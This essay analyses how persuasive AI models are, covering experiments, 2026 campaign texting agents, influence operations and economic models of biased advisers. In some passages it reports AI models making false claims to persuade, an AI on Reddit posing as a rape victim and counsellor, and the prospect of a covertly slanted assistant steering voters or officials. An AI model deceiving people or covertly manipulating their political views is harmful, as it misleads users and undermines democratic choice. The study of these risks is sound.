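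The *Science* study also helps explain why AI has pulled ahead since then. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. The gap between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o was larger, at 3.5 points, though they were apparently the same size and differed only in the additional training OpenAI had given them. The researchers reproduced part of this effect by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be the most persuasive, and always sending that one. This raised a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August version of GPT-4o. So persuasive ability doesn't depend on having the largest or most intelligent model.

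The effect also depends heavily on the subject. In the American part of the *Nature* study, 2,306 citizens chatted with a bot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump about two months before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the bots raised support for their candidate by 2 to 3 points. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of television-style advertisements in earlier American elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, however, the bots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effects also reached double figures in a smaller experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts on whether to legalise psychedelic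 drugs.

A likely explanation is that most Americans had already heard the arguments about Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* supports this, reporting that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. If this explanation is right, AI would have a much smaller effect on a choice between two famous politicians than the roughly 13 points it achieved in the British policy chats. An AI could also outperform every human persuader on such a choice and still change very few minds.

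### More claims, less accuracy

If making more claims is more persuasive, a persuader has a reason to keep making them after running out of good evidence. In the *Science* study, an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of human professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 claims made by the models as accurate. But the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. With the same instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments.

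The number of inaccurate claims rises faster than these percentages because GPT-4o also made more claims overall when it had to concentrate on facts, more than 25 per conversation compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. That is about two inaccurate claims in an ordinary conversation and more than nine in a fact-heavy one. The listener also heard more true claims, perhaps twice as many, so it is hard to say whether a fact-heavy conversation leaves people better or worse informed.

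The researchers also estimated how persuasive a model would be if all the methods they tested were combined. It would shift listeners' views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who were initially opposed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in the experiments.

Making false claims does not seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and the *Science* study, suspects that the models run out of true claims to make and start inventing others. If he is right, the models become less accurate because they make so many claims, and developers could reduce the problem. There is some evidence that they can. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them about 5 percentage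 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

Listeners are poor at detecting a persuader's false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). People also felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Voters therefore respond to what looks like evidence, whether or not it is true, and its accuracy depends on whoever built the model and gave it its instructions.

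In all three countries in the *Nature* study, bots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than bots that supported left-leaning ones, although all of them had instructions to stick to the facts.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in people's views fades within a month. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the *Nature* study about a third remained. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their listeners the same questions again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations about policy. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points.

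These figures suggest that the fading slows down. If 60% of the remaining effect faded each month, about 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% of the effect of the AI conversations remained. Most people may drift back to their old view within weeks, while a few really do change their minds. The comparison is rough, because the follow-ups involved different models and different people, and the 1.9 points could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 3.3. The longest follow-up was also the only part of the 2026 research not registered in advance.

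The persistence also answers one objection to all these experiments, that people give researchers the answer they seem to want. Someone who was only being polite would have no reason to keep it up ten months later. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. The researchers had thought AI's effects might fade faster, because people given a lot of text at once have less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

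When the listeners received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. So this kind of persuasion is most useful to someone who needs a decision soon, such as a fundraiser with a payment form ready or a campaign in its last week. Someone who wants to change opinions lastingly would have to keep talking to people, and experiments with single conversations can't show how well that works.

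### What a paid text chat cannot measure

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid for it. They might have listened even without pay, since participants in the *Science* study could leave with their full fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. But people who hate discussing politics would not have signed up. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). It is unclear which way this biases the results, because the warning may make people more resistant, while curiosity about the AI may make them more attentive.

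We can't tell from an average shift in attitudes whether everyone softened a little or a few people changed sides. Answers on a scale also don't show what people will do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, so their donation experiment, which measured behaviour, is more informative than its small stakes suggest. But giving a pound is a much smaller step than changing a vote, let alone committing a crime.

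Each listener in the experiments heard only one side, for a quarter of an hour, and then answered. Outside the laboratory, the other side would usually get a turn to speak, and it might have the same AI. The experiments compare AI and humans speaking to separate listeners, so they don't show which would be more persuasive if both spoke to the same person.

The *Science* researchers tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the listener, which ranged from telling the model the listener's opinion and reasons to training it on data that also included age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence that political campaigns gain little from tailoring messages to voters' demographics, but they are weak evidence about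 an assistant that can draw on years of conversations with one person.

Voice could matter more, and it might well favour humans. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a talking AI changed people's opinions more than a control conversation did. But only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they could read a transcript as they listened. The study also didn't compare the AI with a human persuader, so it doesn't show which is more persuasive in speech. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a field experiment in which skilled, non-judgemental listening added nothing to the persuasive effect of video conversations, so the sympathy a human voice can show may not be an advantage.

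The throughput explanation gives a better reason to expect a closer contest in speech. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds averages about 34 words a minute. People comfortably talk at about 150 words a minute, so a debater could say nearly 240 words in the same 95 seconds, not far short of the AI's 294. The AI couldn't talk much faster than a human without becoming hard to follow. If its lead comes from volume, most of that lead should disappear in a spoken conversation. The 2026 paper was first titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, but the later version's title appropriately limits the claim to text-based dialogue.

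AI therefore meets the average reading of "superhuman" for small donations as well as for policy, though only in short typed conversations with strangers. Whether it meets the best-human reading is still open, because AI only tied with people at human speed, and a person with prepared text to paste in might do better. But AI's speed still matters outside the experiments, because a long message can change someone's mind through the number of its arguments as well as their quality, and a great deal of persuasion now happens in writing. Ministers who get written briefings are in the same position as the participants in these experiments, except that they have more to read and less time to read it.

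## From a persuasive conversation to a change in society

The experiments used paid volunteers, so they skipped the hardest part of a real campaign, which is getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude, in a passage Clark quotes, that the question is now how, where and on whose behalf AI will persuade people. Where AI tries to persuade people can matter more in an election than how well it argues.

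The number of votes a campaign gains from AI conversations is roughly

*N* × *r* × *e* × *s* − *w*

Here *N* is the number of people the campaign contacts, *r* the share who respond, *e* the share of respondents who change their vote because of the conversation, *s* the share of these changes that last until election day, and *w* the number of votes that rivals win back. The experiments provide some evidence about *e* and *s*, but none about *r*, because everyone in them responded by design, or about *w*, because nobody argued for the other side.

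### A million text messages

In 2026 several American campaigns let AI agents chat with voters by text message, so we now have some real figures for *r*. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients, or 1.7%, had a back-and-forth conversation with the agent. At that rate, a campaign that texted 1,000,000 voters would have 17,000 conversations. If 1 in 25 of those people changed their vote, the campaign would gain 680 votes.

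The 1 in 25 figure is based on a crude assumption that the shift of nearly 4 points among Trump supporters in the *Nature* study means 4 people in 100 changed sides. Somebody whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump, but a smaller shift may be enough to change the vote of somebody near the middle.

On these assumptions the campaign could gain at most 680 votes, because the estimate leaves out fading and rivals. If the conversations happened a month before the election and between a third and two-fifths of their effect survived, about 230 to 270 votes would remain. Some effects last longer. Linch cites a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

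Nobody seems to have measured how many votes a rival campaign could win back. Suppose the other party also texts a million voters and gets the same response rate. In the *Nature* study, pro-Trump bots moved Harris supporters by 2.3 points when the conversations focused on policy. By the same crude conversion, that would win back 391 votes and cut the first campaign's lead from 680 votes to 289. If both sides were equally persuasive, their efforts would cancel out, but either side would lose votes if it alone stopped.

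Parsi's 1.7% may even be too high. In a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That is about 0.9%. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, said in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that 5 to 10% of people respond, but also that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Both statements could be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if his 5 to 10% includes people who reply only to opt out. All these numbers come from campaigns and vendors with something to promote.

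Tadepalli also uses Parsi's 1.7% figure, and adds that only 10 to 20% of those who responded stayed for an hour or more. CBS News got the 1.7% from Parsi's campaign, but the 10 to 20% is Santalucia's estimate for voters who reply to his own firm's agents. He had given KERA News the same range for people who exchange ten or more texts, which could take ten minutes. Conversation length probably matters less than Tadepalli suggests, since the typical conversation in the *Nature* study lasted about six minutes.

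### Reach compared with skill

Doubling the AI's skill, so that it changed 2 votes in 25 instead of 1, would raise the texting campaign's total from 680 votes to 1,360. Moving the conversation to an assistant that 1,000,000 voters already use would do far more. If all of them discussed the election with the assistant, and it argued for one side and changed 1 vote in 25, it would gain up to 40,000 votes, 59 times as many as the texting campaign. Even an AI that could persuade anyone would gain at most 17,000 votes by text message, because only 17,000 people replied.

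No real assistant would reach the ceiling of 40,000 votes. Most people don't ask a chatbot about every election, the owner would have to slant the answers, and some of a million users would notice. But if only one user in ten brought up the election, the assistant would still gain 4,000 votes, nearly six times the texting campaign's total. Some voters do ask chatbots for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing past the mayoral primary. She asked Claude for help, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that Claude was serving any purpose but hers. But she came to it with a question and was ready to act on the answer, which is true of very few people a texting campaign contacts.

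Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also focuses on attention in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He accepts the experimental results but considers persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad. Tadepalli similarly argues that experiments give AI two advantages that a doorstep canvasser lacks: the volunteers probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and they tend to treat the AI as a trusted source.

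This argument is convincing for unsolicited messages, but much less so for an assistant that people consult every day, because they found it useful and were already listening to it before politics came up.

The text campaigns also gave AI little chance to use its skill. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over only when somebody replies. The AI's ability therefore can't do much to raise *r*. Short messages limit the AI too. Convos, which helped build the Wisconsin chatbot, has its agents open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, because its chief executive believes the era of the long political text is over. When AI had to be brief in the experiments, it only tied with the champion debaters. An agent that sends one sentence at a time loses most of its advantage, so 1 in 25 may be too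 optimistic for texting.

The calculation leaves out other effects, some of which would reduce the campaign's gain and some of which would increase it. Many of the people who reply to a candidate are presumably supporters already, so there is no vote to change. Unwanted texts also annoy people. If one in a thousand of the 983,000 who didn't reply were irritated enough to vote for the other side, the campaign would lose 983 votes and end up worse off than if it had done nothing. On the other hand, a conversation may get a supporter to turn out who would have stayed at home, and a persuaded voter may persuade a spouse. The AI can also help without persuading anyone, by identifying people for the candidate to call. Convos scores each person from 0 to 100 on how much they support the candidate, and Parsi personally phoned people whom the system had rated as strongly opposed to him.

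### What AI persuasion costs

People who worry about AI persuasion often point to its low price. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The conversation itself costs almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the saving is only a quarter to a half.

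At those prices, 40,000 votes would cost about $2 million to $3 million, a small sum in a large American race. But the price per vote can't stay that low as a campaign grows. Winslow, in *Study*, an article for the trade publication TV Tech, reported a forecast of $11.6 billion for all political advertising in the 2026 elections. If every $100 of that changed one vote, the total would be 116 million votes, about as many as Americans usually cast in a midterm. Most of the money must therefore go to people who have already made up their minds, or to cancelling out the other side's advertisements. Cheaper persuasion would not change that for two rich parties that both have it, but it would make more difference to someone who could not previously afford to campaign, such as a long-shot candidate like Parsi or a small group with a grievance.

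### The 2026 midterms

The best-known figure about AI in the midterms is the $187 million that campaigns spent on AI-generated ads. It comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that staff identify AI use in the ads they monitor from disclaimers, news reports and visible signs, and take spending estimates from the company AdImpact. They had found 33 ads worth about $20 million by May and 164 worth just under $80 million by early September. They call these totals an undercount, because for many ads nobody can tell for certain whether AI was used, and 78% of the spending they had identified by September went on ads without a disclaimer.

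Deck (2026) noted in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final figure is more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024. But this implies that the 2024 amount was only about $60,000. The $187 million is less than 2% of the $11.6 billion forecast for all political advertising.

NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The headline's judgement comes from strategists, and nobody quoted in the article had measured an ad's effect. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought the ads were not pivotal, partly because many of them were absurd. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, could not remember any of the ads but still considered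 them useful for reinforcing a campaign's message. Tadepalli cites a Poynter article for the claim that the campaigns admitted the ads were not very effective.

Even a careful measurement of these ads' effects would reveal little about the ability that the experiments tested, which was answering one person's objections in conversation. In an AI-generated ad, software makes the images for a short film that is the same for every viewer, and the idea may well come from a consultant. If the Trojan horse ad fails to sway voters in Michigan, that is no evidence about how persuasive a chatbot would be in a ten-minute conversation.

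The text-message agents are a much better comparison, but few campaigns used them. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many. Vector's total later passed 35,000 conversations. If 1 in 25 of those changed a vote, that would be 1,400 votes across all the races Vector worked on.

### Why the result of an election says so little

Tadepalli finds the opinion polls the most compelling evidence. He reasons that if AI messages had changed minds, voters should have swung late towards the side that sent them, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

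Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls did miss by about four points on average across 27 races for governor and senator, with the Democrats' margin at least 2 points too low in 23 of them. But the miss probably has little to do with persuasion. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) attributes most of it to mistaken guesses about who would vote. In the newsletter's own polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. Including less certain voters made the final poll too favourable to Republicans. Harris's 2024 voters seem to have turned out at about 1.14 times the rate of Trump's, but the final poll was based on a ratio of 1.06. Pew, writing in the week of the election, thought it was far too early to name the causes.

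Tadepalli's test would also miss most of any effect the ads had. It can only detect changes that came after the October polls, and nearly $80 million worth of the ads had appeared by early September. The polls would already have included any change those ads made. Polls since 1998 have typically missed by about 2.8 points in either direction, so a half-point gain from AI ads would be indistinguishable from ordinary polling error. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads, either, and they might have lost by more.

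The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. The text-message agents in Parsi's campaign and the Wisconsin race, and those of Vector, all worked for Democrats or groups aligned with them, although experts told KERA News that Republicans were adopting AI faster. These chatbots held some tens of thousands of conversations in a country of more than 300 million people, far too few to explain why Democrats then beat their polls, yet the test would credit them with that result. The polls on vote-switching are just as easy to misread. In mid-October, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who definitely planned to vote told Strength In Numbers that they would back a Democrat for the House. In a survey of the actual electorate, the figure was 7%. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the AI ads helped Republicans late in the campaign.

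A proper test would assign voters to groups at random, and the number of voters needed depends on which ones are compared. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* in vote share in an even race, a researcher needs roughly 4/*d*² people in each group. In the example of the million texts, 680 votes is a difference of 0.068 percentage points between people who get a text and people who don't. Detecting that would take about 8.7 million people in each group, all of whom would have to reveal how they voted. If the researcher instead compared only people who reply, giving half of them a neutral chat, the expected difference would be 4 points and 2,500 people in each group would be enough, which a large campaign could manage.

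The lack of visible effects in 2026 is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect, such as a swing of ten points wherever campaigns used AI, but weak evidence against small ones. In most races, an effect too small to detect is also too small to change the result. But 680 people who change sides can reverse any margin below 1,360 votes, and with hundreds of races in one year, a few may be that close.

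### False accounts and influence operations

Foreign governments have tried AI persuasion with fewer scruples than American campaigns, apparently without much success. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT for influence operations. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that post its content. Many of the groups got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their posts.

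These failures fit the arithmetic of the text campaigns. The Breakout Scale measures spread, so a low score means that hardly anyone outside the operation paid attention. It doesn't measure whether the few real readers found the posts convincing. The first report is also from 2024, and models have become much better since. OpenAI can only report the operations it catches on its own service, so the reports miss groups that run an openly available model on their own computers or avoid detection, and the most competent groups are the most likely to do either. Still, if writing ability had been the main obstacle for propagandists, ChatGPT should have given at least some of these five operations an audience.

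Companies and their supporters may be using similar methods at home. Tadepalli mentions a Midas Project investigation that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account has ever changed anybody's mind on the subject.

He is probably right about any single post, but coordinated accounts can also work by suggesting that many people agree. A reader who finds all of a hundred posts unconvincing may still think that opinion is divided. A legislator's office that counts messages from the public may draw the same conclusion without reading the arguments. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes this idea much further. It argues that AI could influence a person, their close allies, their constituents and their social media all at once, and that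 people have a poor record of resisting beliefs held by many trusted or intelligent people around them.

This is the author's impression of history, not a measurement, and it depends heavily on the word "trusted". Hundreds of strangers on social media would not create the same pressure. To create it, an AI would have to win over someone's real friends and colleagues, or impersonate them well enough to fool a person who knows them. None of the operations Tadepalli describes came close to that. In the story of the politician, the pressure works because the chief of staff is a real person who uses the same AI.

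### The Zurich experiment

One experiment did test covert AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. Researchers from the University of Zurich used GPT-4o to run accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of real users. The AI claimed to be, among other things, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

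Linch compares this result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments of the kind found on the same forum. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign of weak elicitation, meaning that ordinary tests don't bring out everything a model can do. Researchers usually can't let an AI lie about who it is. Linch argues that someone who wanted to do serious harm wouldn't hesitate to, which makes the Zurich study more realistic despite its ethical problems.

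The two percentiles are hard to compare, though, because OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the forum's users decided whether their own minds had changed. The false identities may explain some of the difference, but we can't say how much without a comparison group of honest AI accounts. The experiment also took place on one of the few parts of the internet where strangers ask to be persuaded, so the AI accounts had the attention that text campaigns and foreign propagandists struggle to get. The result shows that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory when they are already listening, as we would expect from the reach calculation.

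False identities could also help AI reach more people. A message from a campaign's "virtual assistant" is easy to ignore, but people may well answer someone who claims to have lived through what they are discussing. The agents that American campaigns used in 2026 were far more restrained. Parsi's told voters at the start that it was a chatbot, those built by Convos discuss only material that the campaign has supplied, and Vector uses a second bot to check the first one's answers. The midterms therefore show what AI achieved for cautious campaigns, but they are much weaker evidence of what it could achieve for one willing to lie.

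### What the gap means for the threshold claim

Linch guesses, with moderate uncertainty, that today's AI is more persuasive overall than the median human but less persuasive than the median professional. Linch bases this more on a general impression of real-world effects than on the limited experiments.

Whether this judgement is fair depends on what counts as persuasion. If 98% of people never reply, even a brilliant persuader will have little effect, so a small effect doesn't show low skill in conversation. But Linch's broad definition includes capturing attention and building relationships. On that definition, an AI that can't get people to listen lacks an important part of the skill, and the judgement makes sense. A defender of the threshold claim could then argue that AI is not yet superhuman in the broad sense and, as the claim predicts, has not yet done major harm through persuasion.

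The prediction has come true so far, but AI can reach more people without becoming more persuasive. In the earlier example of a two-candidate race with a margin of half a percentage point, just over one voter in 400 has to change sides to reverse the result. The more voters have a conversation, the smaller the share of conversations that must succeed. The figures below leave out rival campaigns and the fading of persuasion over time, and are for a campaign that tries to contact every voter.

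| Share of voters who talk with the AI | Share of them who must change sides |
|---|---|
| 0.9%, as in the Wisconsin race | 28%, more than 1 in 4 |
| 1.7%, as in Parsi's campaign | 15%, about 1 in 7 |
| 10% | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |
| 50% | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

With text messages alone, the AI would need to be nearly four times as persuasive as the assumed rate of 1 in 25. Even the shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland would not be enough. For this kind of campaign the threshold claim looks right, and perhaps too cautious, since any persuader would probably fail at Wisconsin's response rate. But an assistant that discussed the election with half of all voters would need to change only 1 in 200 of their votes, an eighth of the assumed rate. A mediocre human persuader might match that rate, but could not talk to half the electorate.

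AI persuasion has therefore been harmless so far mostly because people haven't given it much attention, but they already give AI assistants their attention for other reasons. To cause harm, the owner of an assistant would still have to slant it without being caught, and voters might use several assistants that lean in different directions. These are good reasons to doubt that the harm will happen, but neither depends on how persuasive the AI is.

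Reach limits persuasion even less when the target is one powerful person. The politician in the forum story consults the assistant every day, so *r* is already 1, and the 1.7% response rate among ordinary voters does not reduce the risk.

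## Why biased human advisers have not ruined societies, and whether AI advisers differ

Leaders relied on biased advisers long before AI, and most of their countries survived. The commenter who suggested the threshold claim drew on this experience. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI systems will stand to leaders roughly as technical experts do now.
2. Those experts are often biased. Some exaggerate the threats that their own field studies, and some let their politics colour their advice.
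3. Leaders have trusted such experts too much or too little, and this has not been deadly to democracies.
4. So AI advisers that are biased, but no more capable than human experts, will not be deadly to democracies either.

The commenter added two conditions. Leaders must still be able to understand the issues, at least with help from advisers who oppose one another, and simple default actions, such as leaving a policy unchanged, must not be catastrophic. If these conditions no longer held, leaders would have to defer to their advisers on a massive scale, and past experience with experts would be a poor guide.

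The third premise is less reassuring than it seems, because a democracy can survive advice that does enormous harm. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that tobacco executives maintained for a long time that smoking was safe, and a great many smokers died even though democracies survived. The premise also has possible counterexamples. President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933 after Franz von Papen and others assured him that they could keep Hitler under control, and German democracy ended within months. A defender of the premise can answer that Papen was a scheming politician, not a technical expert, and that the republic was already in crisis. That seems fair, but it limits the premise to experts who want little for themselves.

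### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion*, an economics paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), models a biased adviser using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the outcome truthfully.

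With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it would implicate 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. The judge knows that only half of these 60 are guilty, but a 50% chance of guilt is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts them all. The conviction rate is 60%, although the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

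| What happens to 100 defendants | Convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Innocent but convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best investigation | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| An investigation that reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Every report points to guilt, and the judge believes it | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's evidence. By the judge's standard, the biased adviser has done no harm, even though the evidence sent 30 innocent people to prison along with 30 guilty ones who would otherwise have gone free. A judge who objected to convicting so many innocent people would demand stronger proof. If *p* is the share of defendants who are guilty and *t* is the certainty the judge requires, the prosecutor can get at most *p*/*t* of all defendants convicted, because at least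 a share *t* of those convicted must be guilty. With 30% of defendants guilty, a judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of them all.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor could not do better by communicating in any other way. So even a superhuman prosecutor could not get this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants, and an ordinary prosecutor who controls what gets investigated can reach that limit. The model therefore gives some support to the commenter's calm about biased advisers, but none to the idea that the danger grows with persuasive skill.

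It also matters that a verdict is a yes-or-no decision, much like firing a colleague. When the evidence favours the defendant, the prosecutor loses nothing, because the judge would have acquitted anyway. Decisions that people adjust by degrees can be harder to exploit. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy. Each increase in the bureaucrat's optimism produces less additional effort than the one before, so if the two start with the same beliefs, no policy experiment will help the politician on average.

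The judge avoids harm by reasoning correctly and by knowing how the prosecutor produced the evidence. If either condition fails, the result can be the one shown in the last row of the table. A judge who reasons badly may convict whenever a report points to guilt, even knowing that every report does. A judge who reasons perfectly but mistakes a rigged investigation for a thorough one will make the same errors, and both judges would do better to ignore the prosecutor.

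Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a prosecutor who can conceal results, but not fake them, gains nothing by concealing them if the judge knows which investigation took place, because the judge can draw conclusions from a missing result. In the forum story, the politician doesn't know what the AI looked up, so cannot tell that better counterarguments are missing.

In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether the country's leader dictated it. A reader who knows how often reports are faked can allow for it, but then learns less from the honest ones. Suppose half of the reports to our judge are perfectly accurate and the other half say "guilty" whatever the truth. Of 100 reports, 65 will then say "guilty", and only 30 of those (46%) will be true, so the judge acquits everyone. The judge is no worse off than with no evidence, but the honest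 reports have become useless.

Real leaders can meet these conditions only roughly. One contributor to *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum discussion that applies the model to AI, expects that in most cases nobody could even list the possible states of the world, which the model requires them to do. The model also shows why the second proviso is needed. The judge is guaranteed only to do no worse than by ignoring the prosecutor, which would give the right verdict 70% of the time. That guarantee offers very little protection if ignoring all advice would be catastrophic.

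### One adviser for many leaders

The forum post rejects the first premise. It argues that misaligned human advisers have not been deadly because each could influence few decision-makers, and because those decision-makers still did nearly all the important thinking about whether the advice was true and what the adviser stood to gain. It predicts that AI will combine the roles of an executive assistant and a very competent expert, which few human advisers do.

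When one model advises many leaders, they share its errors. Suppose nine ministers vote on a question and each follows an adviser who is wrong one time in ten. If the advisers err independently, most of the ministers will be wrong about once in 1,100 votes. If all nine consult the same model and get the same answer, they will all be wrong in one vote out of ten. The average number of mistaken ministers is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they can't outvote one another's mistakes. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that if machines held most of the persuasive power, human beliefs across whole societies might become highly correlated with those of the machines, and might depend on the few people who run them.

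Human advisers don't err independently either. Economists who went to the same universities can all miss the same financial crisis. So comparing AI with nine independent advisers exaggerates what AI would change, though even a profession in which most people follow the same ideas has dissenters.

Using several models may help less than it seems. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that language models had a left-leaning bias on questions about German politics, which did not differ significantly by the model's country of origin. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes a simulated pandemic in which more than 70% of the models tested recommended introducing restrictive mandates unconditionally. Agreement doesn't prove that the models were wrong, but it means that a second model's opinion is not fully independent of the first's.

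*LLMs are ideological chameleons* argues, drawing on Brazilian politics, that models adapt to the ideology of the person they are talking to. This suggests a limit to shared errors, because ministers from different parties would get different advice from the same model. Each minister would get flattering advice, but flattery is an old problem for leaders, so AI advisers closely resemble human ones in this respect.

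A shared error is also easier to correct, because one repair fixes it for everybody, but somebody has to notice it first. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the big providers know little about how these companies choose their assistants' settings or how often they change them. A provider could, for instance, make its assistant more soothing about politics and so weaken some people's anger about policing while leaving other people's anger about taxes intact.

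Governments are giving AI the chance to advise many people at once. In January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. He said that the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every unclassified and classified network in the department. The forum post reports this and also quotes a top army general as saying that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". These announcements and anecdotes show that officials have access to AI and that some like it, but not how many decisions it influences. The Pentagon was also planning to use more than one company's models.

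### When the adviser also chooses the reading

An expert usually gives a leader one opinion among many, while other people decide what else the leader sees. AI can do both jobs. According to the forum post, a large share of legislative staff already use AI assistants to summarise bills, find contradictions and prepare for debates. In the model's terms, whoever writes the summary has a good deal of control over the investigation.

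Summaries can mislead even if nobody intends them to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. A classifier labelled each text as positive, negative or neutral, and about 22% of the summaries received a different label from the original. Around 6% of the summaries drew clearly more on the beginning of the text than on the middle. A summary like that could underplay bad news that appears midway through a report.

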